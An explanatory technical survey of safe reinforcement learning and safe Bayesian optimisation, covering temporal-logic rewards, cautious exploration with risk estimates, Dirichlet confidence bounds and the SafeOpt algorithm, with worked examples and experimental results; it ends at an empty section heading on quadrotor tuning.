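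With no discount between rewards, waiting one more step does not lower the value, so a program that always picks the same action from several equally good ones could wait for ever. Hasanbeig and colleagues avoid this by letting the policy choose at random among the best actions. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications Using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) instead discounts every step by an amount that depends on the state. Accepting states earn a reward of $1-\gamma_B$ and have a discount of $\gamma_B$, while all other states have a discount $\gamma$ much closer to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99999$, the short route is worth about 0.900 and the long one 0.9998, and waiting lowers the value slightly. In the paper's theorem, both discounts approach 1, and $1-\gamma$ shrinks faster than $1-\gamma_B$.

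### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

All these theorems concern the limit of unlimited experience. An engineer would also like to know how many samples are enough to learn a good policy. The usual answer is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee that the policy will be close to optimal with high probability after a number of samples calculated in advance from the size of the problem and the required accuracy.

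*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2022) proves that a PAC guarantee is possible only for formulas whose truth is always settled within a fixed number of steps. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) proves that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications in general, and that some kinds of translation from LTL to rewards are impossible.

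A machine with two buttons shows why. The agent must press one of them at every step, forever, and must never cause an explosion. One button is harmless, and the other causes an explosion with probability $p > 0$ at each press. Always pressing the harmless button satisfies the rule with probability 1, while always pressing the other satisfies it with probability 0, however small $p$ is. If $p$ is one in a million, 10,000 trial presses of the dangerous button have only a 1% chance of revealing it. Without an explosion, the agent has no evidence about which button to avoid, and alternating between them will also eventually cause an explosion with probability 1. For any fixed number of trials, a small enough $p$ causes the same problem.

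The result depends on both the rule having no time limit and the agent not knowing how small a nonzero probability can be. If the rule covers only the next 100 presses, a dangerous button with $p$ of one in a million causes an explosion in about 0.01% of runs, so choosing it by mistake hardly matters. If the agent knows that $p$ is either 0 or at least 0.001, 3,000 presses without an explosion rule out the dangerous button with 95% confidence. The same kind of knowledge lets a robust shield rule out outcomes it has never observed.

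Earlier work had used both kinds of restriction. Hasanbeig and colleagues describe a method by Fu and Topcu that estimates the probability of satisfaction over a finite number of steps to within a stated error, and one by Brázdil and colleagues that requires the smallest transition probability to be known. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2024) keeps the unlimited horizon but lets the number of samples depend on how long a policy's runs take to settle into satisfying the formula. This is consistent with the impossibility result, because that time can be arbitrarily long and a designer may not know it.

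The impossibility result does not contradict the satisfaction theorem, because an agent that keeps learning may converge to the best policy even though nobody can calculate in advance when it will be close. This is a serious limitation for a safety rule, since the dangerous button will look harmless for most of training.

### Experiments in finite environments

The first experiments tested the method on a simulated robot in a 40-by-40 grid, where a move worked as intended 85% of the time and otherwise took the robot to a random neighbouring cell. In two other environments, Hasanbeig and colleagues compared the estimated probability of satisfying the specification with the exact value from PRISM, a program that computes such probabilities from a complete model, and the error converged to zero.

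They also tested a small *Pac-Man* game, in which the player had to collect two pieces of food in either order without meeting a ghost. The ghosts chased the player 90% of the time. After about 20,000 episodes, the agent had a stable policy that won in around 25 steps. Ordinary Q-learning with a reward for winning won only occasionally. Its state did not include the automaton state, so it had no record of which food the player had eaten, and the comparison mainly shows the value of that record.

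The table shows some of the 29 experiments in the 2023 version, each averaged over ten training runs. The learner's estimate comes from its own Q-values, and the exact probability comes from PRISM.

| Task | Environment states | Automaton states | Learner's estimate | Exact probability | Episodes with Büchi automaton | Episodes with Rabin automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol two regions, avoid a third | 25 | 3 | 0.994 | 1 | 500 | 1,000 |
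| Collect three items in order, then reach a table | 100 | 5 | 0.993 | 1 | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Frozen lake: reach the goal | 1,600 | 3 | 0.969 | 0.972 | 5,000 | 9,400 |
| Frozen lake: four regions in order, small | 120 | 6 | 0.846 | 0.973 | 2,000 | 9,000 |
| Frozen lake: four regions in order, medium | 400 | 6 | 0.735 | 0.972 | 7,000 | Timed out |
| Frozen lake: four regions in order, large | 1,600 | 6 | 0.947 | 0.947 | 5,000 | Timed out |
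| *Pac-Man*, large | 4,251,000 | 6 | 0.282 | Timed out | 180,000 | Timed out |

PRISM could solve 20 of the 29 tasks, and in 18 of them the learner's estimate was within 0.06 of the exact value. The two exceptions were the small and medium versions of the frozen-lake task with four regions, where the estimates were too low by 0.13 and 0.24 and varied a lot between runs. The large version did better, so size alone does not explain the errors. No exact value is available for *Pac-Man*, so the estimate of 0.28 may be close to the best possible result or far below it.

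In tasks where learning converged with both automata, the Rabin version needed 1.7 to 5 times as many episodes as the other. It timed out in five tasks. These results support the choice of automaton better than an earlier comparison with a published Rabin-based method on the patrol task. In that comparison, logically constrained learning needed 50 iterations and 75 product states, while the older method needed 600 and 150. However, the older method also had to estimate transition probabilities, so the automaton was not the only difference.

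The results table does not report how often the agents broke their rules during training. For the patrol task, it shows that the agent learnt to avoid the forbidden region, but not how many times the agent entered the region before learning this.

### Continuous states and software

For environments with continuous states, Hasanbeig and colleagues replace the table of estimates with neural networks, one for each automaton state. They first tried a single network with the automaton state as an extra input, but it performed poorly. They attribute this to the network treating some automaton states as close to each other, with no basis in the automaton. Separate networks avoid this problem, and information still passes between them because the value of a step that changes the automaton state is calculated using the new state's network.

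One version collects experience first, then trains the networks in batches, beginning with those for the accepting states so that values spread backwards to the start. It handles continuous states but only a finite list of actions. Another version also handles continuous actions, such as the force on a cart. For each automaton state, it trains an "actor" network that chooses the action and a "critic" network that estimates its value.

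In the cart task, a cart balancing a pole must keep visiting a yellow and a green region without letting the pole fall or entering a red region. The formula is of the same type as the one for the charger and the loading bay. The agent learnt the task in about 100 episodes, compared with 420 using a Rabin automaton. In a simulated Mars rover task with 13 automaton states, it needed 17,000 episodes, and the Rabin version timed out.

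The hardest test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player has to climb down a ladder, jump over a skull, fetch a key and return to open a door. An ordinary agent almost never completes this sequence by chance, so it has no reward to learn from. The formula specifies the intermediate steps, and the automaton rewards progress through them. The agent learnt to open the door after about 400,000 episodes and more than 4,000 minutes of computing. It succeeded partly because the designer had broken the task into steps and labelled the places that matter.

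The satisfaction theorem gives little assurance for these versions because learning with neural networks generally lacks a convergence guarantee. To help the networks learn, the program also adds a small random positive amount to every reward, including those that would otherwise be 0. The rule that discounts only rewarded steps, if applied literally, then discounts every step, so the preference for short, risky routes can return.

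Hasanbeig and colleagues have published their code as a Python package, LCRL, with instructions for reproducing the experiments. The method learns a policy for one formula, so a new formula requires new training. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) instead trains a single policy that receives a sequence of labels to reach and labels to avoid. For a new formula, the program finds such sequences in the formula's Büchi automaton, and the policy can attempt the task without further training.

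## Restricting exploration in logically constrained learning

An automaton-based reward does not stop a robot from falling down the stairs while it learns. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020) therefore add a second, cautious learner in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*. The goal-seeking learner still uses Q-learning with the automaton's reward. The cautious learner estimates the risk of each action from nearby labels and past moves, and removes actions whose estimated risk is too high. The remaining states and actions, called the safe padding, increase as the agent gains experience. They compare this to a trainee helicopter pilot who lifts off slightly, lands again, and tries more only once the controls are familiar.

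### Estimating the risk of an action

The agent observes the labels of all states within $r_o$ moves of its position, whereas the basic method needs only the label of the current state. A visible state counts as safe if its label would not send the automaton from its current state to a dead end. Using the current automaton state to check every visible state keeps the calculation small, but it can miss violations that depend on the order of visits. Suppose a robot must not enter a clean room directly after a muddy one. Before the robot enters the muddy room, the automaton still permits the clean room, so both count as safe even if the clean room is the only way out of the muddy one.

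The agent also starts with a belief about how its own actions work, which may be wrong. It then counts outcomes. If $\Psi(s,a)$ is the count for action $a$ in state $s$, and $\psi(s,a,s')$ the count for arriving in $s'$, the estimated probability is

$$\hat P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{\psi(s,a,s')}{\Psi(s,a)}.$$

$\Psi$ starts at 1 to avoid division by zero, and the first move sets both counts to 2. The first outcome observed therefore gets probability 1. The risk calculation uses only these point estimates, so it treats an outcome seen in one trial out of one the same as an outcome seen in a thousand trials out of a thousand.

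To calculate the risk over a horizon of $H$ steps, the program sets $u_H(x)=1$ for every visible safe state and 0 for every other state, then works backwards:

$$u_k(x) = \min_{a} \sum_{x'} \hat P(x' \mid x,a)\,u_{k+1}(x'), \qquad U_H(s,a) = 1 - \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,u_0(s').$$

The minimum means $U_H(s,a)$ is the risk if the agent behaves as badly as possible after action $a$. Jansen and colleagues considered the same assumption for shields. Suppose a robot that always moves as intended steps to a cell beside a river. The risk is 0 if the robot behaves safely afterwards, but the formula gives 1 because the robot could walk into the water next.

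### How the two learners interact

The cautious learner removes every action whose risk is at least a threshold $p_{\text{critical}}$ and ranks the others from safest to riskiest. On the first visit to a state, the agent may take only the safest action. With more visits, the list of permitted actions grows and the horizon shrinks from $r_o$ to 1. The agent takes the permitted action with the highest value of $Q - r_p U_H$, where $r_p$ is the reward for reaching an accepting set that is still due. It then uses the outcome to update the Q-estimate and the counts.

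The padding grows with the number of visits to a state, even if the agent has not tried every action there. A robot that has gone north at a crossing a hundred times may then be allowed to go east, although its estimate for going east is still the initial belief. The pseudocode also doesn't specify what the agent does if every action reaches the threshold.

Suppose a robot stands with water to its east, and the cell to the north is safe whatever the robot does there. The threshold is 0.1, the horizon is one step, and the robot initially believes that going north always works.

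1. Before any moves, the estimated risk of going north is 0, so the cautious learner allows it.
2. The robot goes north successfully on three occasions. The counts are $\Psi = 4$ and $\psi(\text{north}) = 4$, and the risk is still 0.
3. On the fourth attempt it slips into the water. Now $\Psi = 5$, with a count of 4 for north and 1 for water.
4. The revised risk is $1 - (0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0) = 0.2$, so the cautious learner blocks the action.

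The robot had to fall in before the estimate rose above zero. Once the action is blocked, the robot collects no more data on it in this cell, so the estimate stays at 0.2 even if the true probability is 0.01.

### What the guarantee covers

The theoretical guarantee concerns the final policy, and no theorem in the paper limits the number or probability of violations during training. Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that Q-learning still converges to a policy with the highest probability of satisfying the formula, because it can learn from actions that another policy chose. But convergence requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, and permanently blocking an action prevents this. They reply that an optimal policy would never take the blocked actions, but acknowledge that the threshold can change the final policy where acting safely conflicts with acting optimally.

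### The Cautious RL experiments

In the first test, a robot on a 20-by-20 grid had to cross a bridge surrounded by unsafe cells. Each move worked as intended with probability 0.85 and otherwise took the robot to a random cell in its neighbourhood. The robot could observe labels two cells away and initially believed that its moves always worked. In the second test, a *Pac-Man* player had to collect two pieces of food while avoiding four ghosts.

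| Task | Episodes | Failed without padding | Failed with padding | Succeeded without padding | Succeeded with padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid | 500 | 36.48% | 0% | 63.52% | 100% |
| *Pac-Man* | 20,000 | 52.69% | 10.77% | 47.31% | 89.23% |

On the grid, learning also converged faster, in 170 episodes instead of 500. The researchers deliberately chose a threshold of 0.82, close to the 0.85 probability that a move succeeds, and an observation radius close to the width of the bridge gap, so the test does not show how the method performs without such tuning. They write that both should be set conservatively when the environment is unknown. A threshold of 0.82 is less permissive than it sounds, because the risk is calculated assuming the worst later actions.

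The *Pac-Man* results are harder to interpret because the paper reports that the player without padding needed 80,000 episodes for its first win, which is difficult to reconcile with a success rate of 47% over 20,000 episodes.

### Adding a measure of confidence

Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, address the problem that an estimated risk says nothing about how much data it rests on. They use an ordinary reward instead of a temporal-logic task, and their agent observes which nearby states are unsafe. For each action in each state, the agent holds a Dirichlet distribution, which represents a belief about unknown probabilities by giving each outcome $j$ a positive number $\alpha_j$. Observing an outcome adds 1 to its number. With $\alpha_0 = \sum_j \alpha_j$, the expected probability of outcome $j$ and its variance are

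$$\bar p_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(p_j) = \frac{\alpha_j(\alpha_0 - \alpha_j)}{\alpha_0^2(\alpha_0+1)}.$$

The expected risk $\bar\varrho$ over $m$ steps follows from the same backward calculation as in a probabilistic shield, with these expected probabilities in place of known ones. It assumes the safest later actions, where the 2020 method assumed the worst. Its variance $\bar V$ depends on how uncertain each transition probability is and how strongly the risk responds to it:

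$$\bar V = \nabla g^{\top}\,\Sigma\,\nabla g,$$

where $g$ is the risk as a function of all the transition probabilities, $\nabla g$ its gradient and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix. For one step this is exact. For longer horizons it is an approximation, because the risk then involves products of probabilities.

Cantelli's inequality turns the mean and variance into a bound. With probability at least $C$ under the agent's belief, the risk is at most

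$$\Phi = \bar\varrho + \sqrt{\frac{\bar V\,C}{1-C}}.$$

This holds for any distribution with that mean and variance. The agent may take an action only if $\Phi$ is at most a chosen limit $\Phi_{\max}$.

Suppose the robot beside the water now starts with 12 for moving as intended and 1 for each of four other outcomes, one of which is falling into the water. The limit is 10%, and $C = 0.9$ puts the bound three standard deviations above the mean. The table shows what happens if the robot does not fall in.

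| Moves observed | Expected risk | Standard deviation | Bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | 5.9% | 23.9% | Block |
| 4 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 19.3% | Block |
| 24 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 9.8% | Allow |

If the test had used only the expected risk, the robot could have taken the action from the start. If the twenty-fifth move ends in the water, the expected risk rises to 4.9% and the bound to 14.8%, so the action is blocked again.

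A blocked action produces no data, so the robot could never reach 24 moves if $C$ stayed at 0.9. Mitta and colleagues therefore lower $C$ as visits to the state increase. At $C = 0.5$ the bound is one standard deviation above the mean, and four moves are enough to allow the action. As $C$ approaches 0, only the expected risk counts. If no action passes the test, the agent enters a "safety mode" and takes the action with the lowest expected risk.

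Their theorem shows that the estimated risk converges to the true risk, with approximately normal error of variance $\bar V$. It assumes that the agent tries every reachable state-action pair infinitely often, but blocking actions may prevent this. With little data, the bound is only as good as the prior. The limit applies to each decision separately, so the total risk of a run can exceed it, as with probabilistic shields.

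### The Safeguarded Progress experiments

Mitta and colleagues tested the method on another 20-by-20 bridge task, in which moves worked as intended 96% of the time. They compared three priors. The uninformative prior assigned 1 to every outcome. The weak prior assigned 12 to the intended move and the accurate prior assigned 96, and both assigned 1 to every other outcome. The table gives averages over ten agents that could move in four directions or stay. The remaining episodes reached the limit of 400 steps.

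| Prior and risk limit | Episodes | Fell in | Crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative, 33% | 500 | 54.2 (10.8%) | 404.3 (80.9%) |
| Uninformative, 1% | 1,500 | 417.9 (27.9%) | 506.0 (33.7%) |
| Weak, 33% | 500 | 32.1 (6.4%) | 424.3 (84.9%) |
| Weak, 1% | 500 | 0.5 (0.1%) | 384.6 (76.9%) |
| Accurate, 1% | 500 | 14.4 (2.9%) | 407.4 (81.5%) |
| Accurate, 0.33% | 500 | 1.1 (0.2%) | 421.3 (84.3%) |
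| Q-learning with a penalty | 1,500 | 990.5 (66.0%) | 414.6 (27.6%) |

Q-learning had almost no successful crossings in its first 500 episodes. The restricted agents did better partly because they avoided early falls and so explored more of the grid in each episode.

A stricter limit did not always reduce falls. With the uninformative prior and a 1% limit, every action near the water exceeded the limit, so the agent entered safety mode and chose at random. If that action was harmless, it then had the lowest expected risk, and the agent repeated it on every later visit. One agent kept choosing "stay" in a cell near the water and could leave only by slipping.

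The weak prior was also safer than the accurate one at the same limit. It set the chance of slipping in each wrong direction at 6.25% instead of the true 1%, so the agent stayed an extra cell away from the water. But when the agent could also move diagonally, the weak prior with a 1% limit led to 14.5 falls and only 17.6 crossings in 500 episodes. The accurate prior with a 0.33% limit worked well with both sets of moves, but it requires engineers to know how slippery the grid is.

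In *Pac-Man*, the agent started with the uninformative prior and a 33% limit. When it looked two steps ahead, it took 311 episodes to exceed a 75% success rate and lost 77 of them. When it looked three steps ahead, it took 275 and lost 68. Both loss rates are about 25%, as expected when training stops at 75% success. Each of these results comes from a single agent. Q-learning won none of its 1,500 games. The experiments don't include a shield or the 2020 method, so they show only that the restrictions improve on Q-learning.

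### Compared with a shield computed in advance

Hasanbeig and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a shield requires an abstraction of the MDP. This earlier description is more accurate than the claim in both papers that the agent must observe the entire MDP, which overstates how much shields differ from the cautious methods. The abstraction must still cover every danger in the environment before learning starts, while the cautious methods need only nearby labels and a rough idea of how the agent moves. They also limit the calculation to the agent's surroundings, and their estimates can improve with experience.

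In return, they give up the guarantee that the agent never breaks the rule, partly because the probabilities are estimates and partly because the horizon is short. At 94 litres, for example, the water tank's shield blocks opening the valve because the level could reach 100 litres three seconds later. A two-step calculation allows the action, even with the correct flow limits, because the level can reach at most 98 litres in two steps.

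Robust shielding, the method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, lies between these approaches because it learns probabilities from data but keeps a statistical guarantee for whole runs.

### Planning with uncertain beliefs

Recent work uses the agent's uncertainty to plan exploration as well as restrict it. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) adds the agent's belief to the state, alongside its position and the state of the automaton for the LTL task. An action can then be valuable for what its outcome would reveal about the environment.

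Solving this enlarged problem exactly is usually impractical, so before each move the program searches a tree of possible futures. It simulates moves in models of the environment drawn from the current belief, and updates the belief and the automaton state along the way. If a simulated run reaches a dead end in the automaton, the program stops the run and gives it a value of 0.

Hau and Abate report better task satisfaction with less data than model-free methods, and fewer violations during training when they apply the approach to cautious learning. The search approximates the policy that maximises expected return under the agent's belief. This objective alone does not limit the risk of any single action, so a prior that makes falls seem unlikely can lead the robot too close to the stairs.

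## Safe Bayesian optimisation: testing only what is already certified

Robust shields and cautious learners estimate each action separately, whereas Bayesian optimisation assumes that similar settings give similar results. Testing one setting therefore also provides evidence about neighbouring settings, so a search can move outwards from a setting known to be safe. Each test is a complete trial, such as a five-second flight with a given pair of controller gains, that returns one or a few scores.

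### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before any tests, the engineer chooses a mean function, usually zero, and a kernel $k(x,x')$, which gives the covariance between the function's values at two settings. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel

$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\Big),$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the function's values before testing and $\ell$ is the length scale. If two settings are much closer than $\ell$, their values are almost the same. If they are several times $\ell$ apart, a test of one provides hardly any information about the other.

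After $n$ tests with results $\mathbf{y}$, the prediction for a setting $x$ is a normal distribution with mean and variance

$$\mu_n(x) = \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K + \omega^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \sigma_n^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K + \omega^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x).$$

Here $K$ contains the covariances between the tested settings, $\mathbf{k}(x)$ contains those between $x$ and each tested setting, and $\omega^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise. The posterior variance at $x$ depends on which settings were tested, but not on the results.

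Suppose $s = 1$, $\ell = 1$ and $\omega^2 = 0.01$, and a single test at $x = 0$ gives a result of 2. The table shows the predictions, with bounds two standard deviations from the mean.

| Setting | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.78 | 2.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 2.70 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | −0.39 | 2.80 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 | −1.98 | 2.02 |

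An acquisition rule uses these predictions to choose the next test. One of the simplest rules selects the setting with the highest upper bound, $\mu_n(x) + \beta\sigma_n(x)$, which favours settings with a high predicted value or high uncertainty. With $\beta = 2$, it chooses $x = 1$ from the four settings in the table. If a value below 0 damages the system, this test has about a 7% chance of damaging it.

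Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, reviewed 110 studies that used Bayesian optimisation on real hardware and found only one that replaced the Gaussian process with another kind of model. They say the method needs tens of experiments, compared with millions for deep reinforcement learning. It needs fewer because it keeps a standard controller and adjusts typically fewer than ten of its parameters, so the controller's structure limits how good the result can be.

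### Two meanings of constrained Bayesian optimisation

In the first and older sense, constrained Bayesian optimisation requires only the final answer to meet the constraints. Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, give the example of a company that wants a biscuit with as few calories as possible that at least 95% of tasters still like. Because taste tests are noisy, the company can never be certain that a recipe qualifies. They therefore write the problem as

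$$\min_x \mathbb{E}[f(x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big(c_k(x) \ge 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta_k \text{ for every constraint } k,$$

where $f$ is the number of calories, $c_k(x) \ge 0$ means that recipe $x$ meets constraint $k$, and $\delta_k$ is the permitted doubt. The probability describes the company's uncertainty about the recipe and applies to the recipe it finally chooses. A bad recipe along the way costs only the ingredients and the tasters' time.

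The usual acquisition rule for such problems starts from the expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best acceptable result so far, counting any shortfall as zero. It multiplies this by the probability that the candidate meets the constraints:

$$a(x) = \mathrm{EI}(x)\,\prod_k \Pr\big(c_k(x) \ge 0\big).$$

*Predictive Entropy Search for Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2015) traces this rule to Schonlau and colleagues in 1998 and notes that several groups later developed it independently. Suppose one candidate has an expected improvement of 1.0 and a 0.6 probability of meeting the constraints, while another has an expected improvement of 0.3 and a probability of 0.99. Multiplying the two numbers gives scores of 0.6 and 0.297, so the program tests the first candidate, which has a 40% chance of violating a constraint.

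Violations can even help this kind of search, because tests outside the acceptable region help the model to locate its boundary. Gardner, Kusner and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Inequality Constraints*, developed the method for problems where checking a constraint takes as much work as measuring the objective and where the acceptable region may be small. In one simulated problem, the method violated the constraint in 14 of 30 tests, mostly close to good solutions, while settings chosen at random violated it in 22 of 30. In another, the acceptable region was so small that 30 random tests all missed it, but the constrained search found it by using the results of tests that had violated the constraint.

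Gardner and colleagues also tuned a fast approximate method for searching a database, aiming for the highest speed without more classification errors than an exact search. Between 54% and 97% of the tests broke the limit on errors, depending on the data set. On seven of the eight data sets, this share was at least as high as with random testing. The fastest acceptable settings are those where the approximation is almost too rough, so optimising for speed leads to repeated tests near the error limit. Many physical systems have the same problem. For example, a car's fastest safe cornering speed is just below the speed at which it skids.

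If no setting yet meets the probability requirement, Gelbart and colleagues' method ignores the objective and tests the setting most likely to satisfy the constraints. The method therefore needs no safe starting point, but it looks for one by trial and error. They recognise that this is unsuitable for a chemical experiment in which some combinations of reagents explode. There, the chemist has to list the dangerous combinations beforehand so that the program can exclude them.

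Safe Bayesian optimisation, the second sense, requires every test to be safe, although nobody can list the dangerous settings in advance. The search must therefore find the boundary of the safe settings without testing any setting beyond it.

### How SafeOpt chooses a test

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, on which most later methods build. In its original form, one function $f$ measures both performance and safety. For example, a doctor looking for the best way to stimulate a patient's spinal cord wants a strong muscle response and must avoid any stimulation whose response falls below a threshold $h$.

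The algorithm receives a finite list $D$ of settings, a Gaussian process prior, the threshold, and a seed set $S_0$ of settings known to be safe. It also receives a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how steep the function can be. For any two settings, the values differ by at most $L\,d(x,x')$, where $d$ is the distance between them. Round $t$ then runs as follows:

1. For each setting, the program computes the interval $\mu_{t-1}(x) \pm \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)$ and keeps the part that overlaps with the intervals from all earlier rounds. The ends of the remaining interval are the lower bound $l_t(x)$ and the upper bound $u_t(x)$.
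2. It updates the safe set. A setting is certified if some setting in the previous safe set has a lower bound high enough to cover the distance between them:
$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \{\, x' \in D \mid l_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h \,\}.$$
3. It finds the potential maximisers, the certified settings that could still turn out to be the best:
$$M_t = \{\, x \in S_t \mid u_t(x) \ge \max_{x' \in S_t} l_t(x') \,\}.$$
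4. It finds the expanders, the certified settings where a good result could certify a new one:
$$G_t = \{\, x \in S_t \mid u_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h \text{ for some } x' \in D \setminus S_t \,\}.$$
5. It tests the setting in $M_t \cup G_t$ with the widest interval and updates the Gaussian process with the result.

The search can stop when no interval in $M_t \cup G_t$ is wider than a chosen accuracy $\epsilon$. The program then recommends the certified setting with the highest lower bound. It keeps only the overlap of successive intervals, so intervals never widen and certified settings stay certified. The seed settings start with a lower bound of $h$, so initially they certify only themselves.

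### The search in one dimension

Suppose the threshold is 0, the function's slope is at most 2 in magnitude, and the only seed is $x = 0$. The engineer can increase $x$ in steps of 0.1. If the lower bound at a certified setting is $b$, every setting within $b/2$ of it is also certified.

| Setting tested | Lower bound after the test | Distance it covers | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
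| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The steps shorten as the measured values approach the threshold. A looser slope bound would slow the search from the start. With $L = 4$, the first test would certify settings only up to 0.25.

The program now has to choose its next test from the settings between 0 and 0.9. To keep the example short, the table lists only five of these settings, with an assumed interval for each.

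| Setting | Interval | Width | Could be the best | Could certify $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 0.2 | Yes | No |
| 0.2 | 0.7 to 1.5 | 0.8 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.2 | No | No |
| 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| 0.9 | −0.1 to 0.6 | 0.7 | No | Yes |

The highest lower bound is 1.0, so only the first two settings could be the best. A result of 0.6 at 0.9 would guarantee at least $0.6 - 2 \times 0.1 = 0.4$ at $x = 1$, so 0.9 is an expander. The program tests 0.2 because that setting has the widest interval. If the test narrows that interval to a width of less than 0.7, the program tests 0.9 next. The interval for 0.9 reaches slightly below the threshold, but the lower bound of 0.2 at 0.8 and the limit on the slope guarantee that the true value at 0.9 is at least 0.

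A simpler rule, which Sui and colleagues call Safe-UCB and use for comparison, always tests the certified setting with the highest upper bound. In the example it would never test 0.9, because the upper bound there is 0.6 and the value at 0 is at least 1.0. If the function rises to 3 somewhere beyond $x = 1$, Safe-UCB would miss it, whereas SafeOpt tests settings with low values at the edge of the safe set to expand it.

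### What the theorem guarantees

No safe method can promise to find the best setting overall, since that setting may lie beyond a region that the search cannot cross safely. Sui and colleagues therefore compare the result with the best setting that a careful search could reach. If the search can learn $f$ only to within $\epsilon$, then one round of certification extends a set $S$ to

$$R_\epsilon(S) = S \cup \{\, x \in D \mid f(x') - \epsilon - L\,d(x',x) \ge h \text{ for some } x' \in S \,\}.$$

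Applying this repeatedly to the seed set until it stops growing gives the reachable set $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$. In the one-dimensional example with $\epsilon = 0.1$, certifying the next setting requires a true value of at least $0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3$ at the current edge. The search stops where the value at the edge falls below 0.3, even if the next setting is safe.

The theorem establishes that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, two things hold together. Every test is safe, so $f(x_t) \ge h$ in every round. And after a finite number of tests $t^*$, the recommended setting $\hat x_t$ is nearly as good as the best reachable one:

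$$f(\hat x_t) \ge \max_{x \in \bar R_\epsilon(S_0)} f(x) - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t \ge t^*.$$

The theorem has these premises:

- The seed set contains at least one setting, and all its settings are safe.
- The Lipschitz constant $L$ is correct.
- The function fits the kernel. Formally, its squared norm in the kernel's function space, which measures how complicated the function is by the kernel's standards, is at most a known number $B$.
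- The noise averages zero whatever the earlier results were, and never exceeds a fixed size.
- The intervals are wide enough, which $\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta)$ ensures. Here $\gamma_t$ is the largest amount of information that $t$ tests can provide about the function.

The safety proof is short once the intervals are in place. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, they contain the true values for every setting in every round. In that case, if a certified setting $x$ certifies $x'$, then

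$$f(x') \ge f(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge l_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h.$$

The permitted failure probability $\delta$ covers the entire search, unlike the per-action threshold of a typical probabilistic shield.

For the claim about near-optimality, Sui and colleagues consider a stretch of rounds in which the safe set does not grow. The widest interval then keeps shrinking. Once all the expanders' intervals are narrower than $\epsilon$, either the next test certifies something new or the search has already certified everything within reach. Once the potential maximisers' intervals are that narrow, the recommended setting is within $\epsilon$ of the best one in the safe set. This takes at most $t^*$ tests, the smallest number that satisfies

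$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}\gamma_{t^*}} \ge \frac{8\,\big(|\bar R_0(S_0)| + 1\big)}{\epsilon^2 \log(1 + \omega^{-2})},$$

where $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ is the number of settings reachable with exact measurements.

The bound is too large to be useful for planning. With 100 reachable settings, a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $t^*$ exceeds 700 million. The safety guarantee applies from the first test, but it depends on $L$ and $B$, which engineers rarely know.

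### Tests on simulated functions and recorded data

Sui and colleagues first drew 100 random functions from a Gaussian process, which matched the method's assumptions. On each function, they ran each algorithm for 100 tests from each of 100 safe starting points. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB rarely tested a setting below the threshold, while an ordinary search using the highest-upper-bound rule did so repeatedly. On average, SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable value than Safe-UCB, which sometimes got stuck.

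They then tested the algorithms on two sets of recorded data. In the first, the algorithms recommended films from a database of 1,682, and a recommendation counted as unsafe if the user had rated the film below the average of all ratings. For one user who liked *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt's first four recommendations were all safe, but the ordinary search's fourth was unsafe. In the second, the algorithms chose electrode positions for spinal stimulation using data on injured rats, and a position counted as safe if the muscle response reached a minimum level. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB explored a large part of the reachable set, while the ordinary search soon chose an unsafe setting.

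Even the safe methods occasionally recommended a film below the threshold, which a high-probability guarantee allows. In the spinal task, the researchers fitted the kernel to 351 recorded stimulations. A doctor treating the first patient with a new device would have much less information for choosing the kernel.

### Tuning a quadrotor

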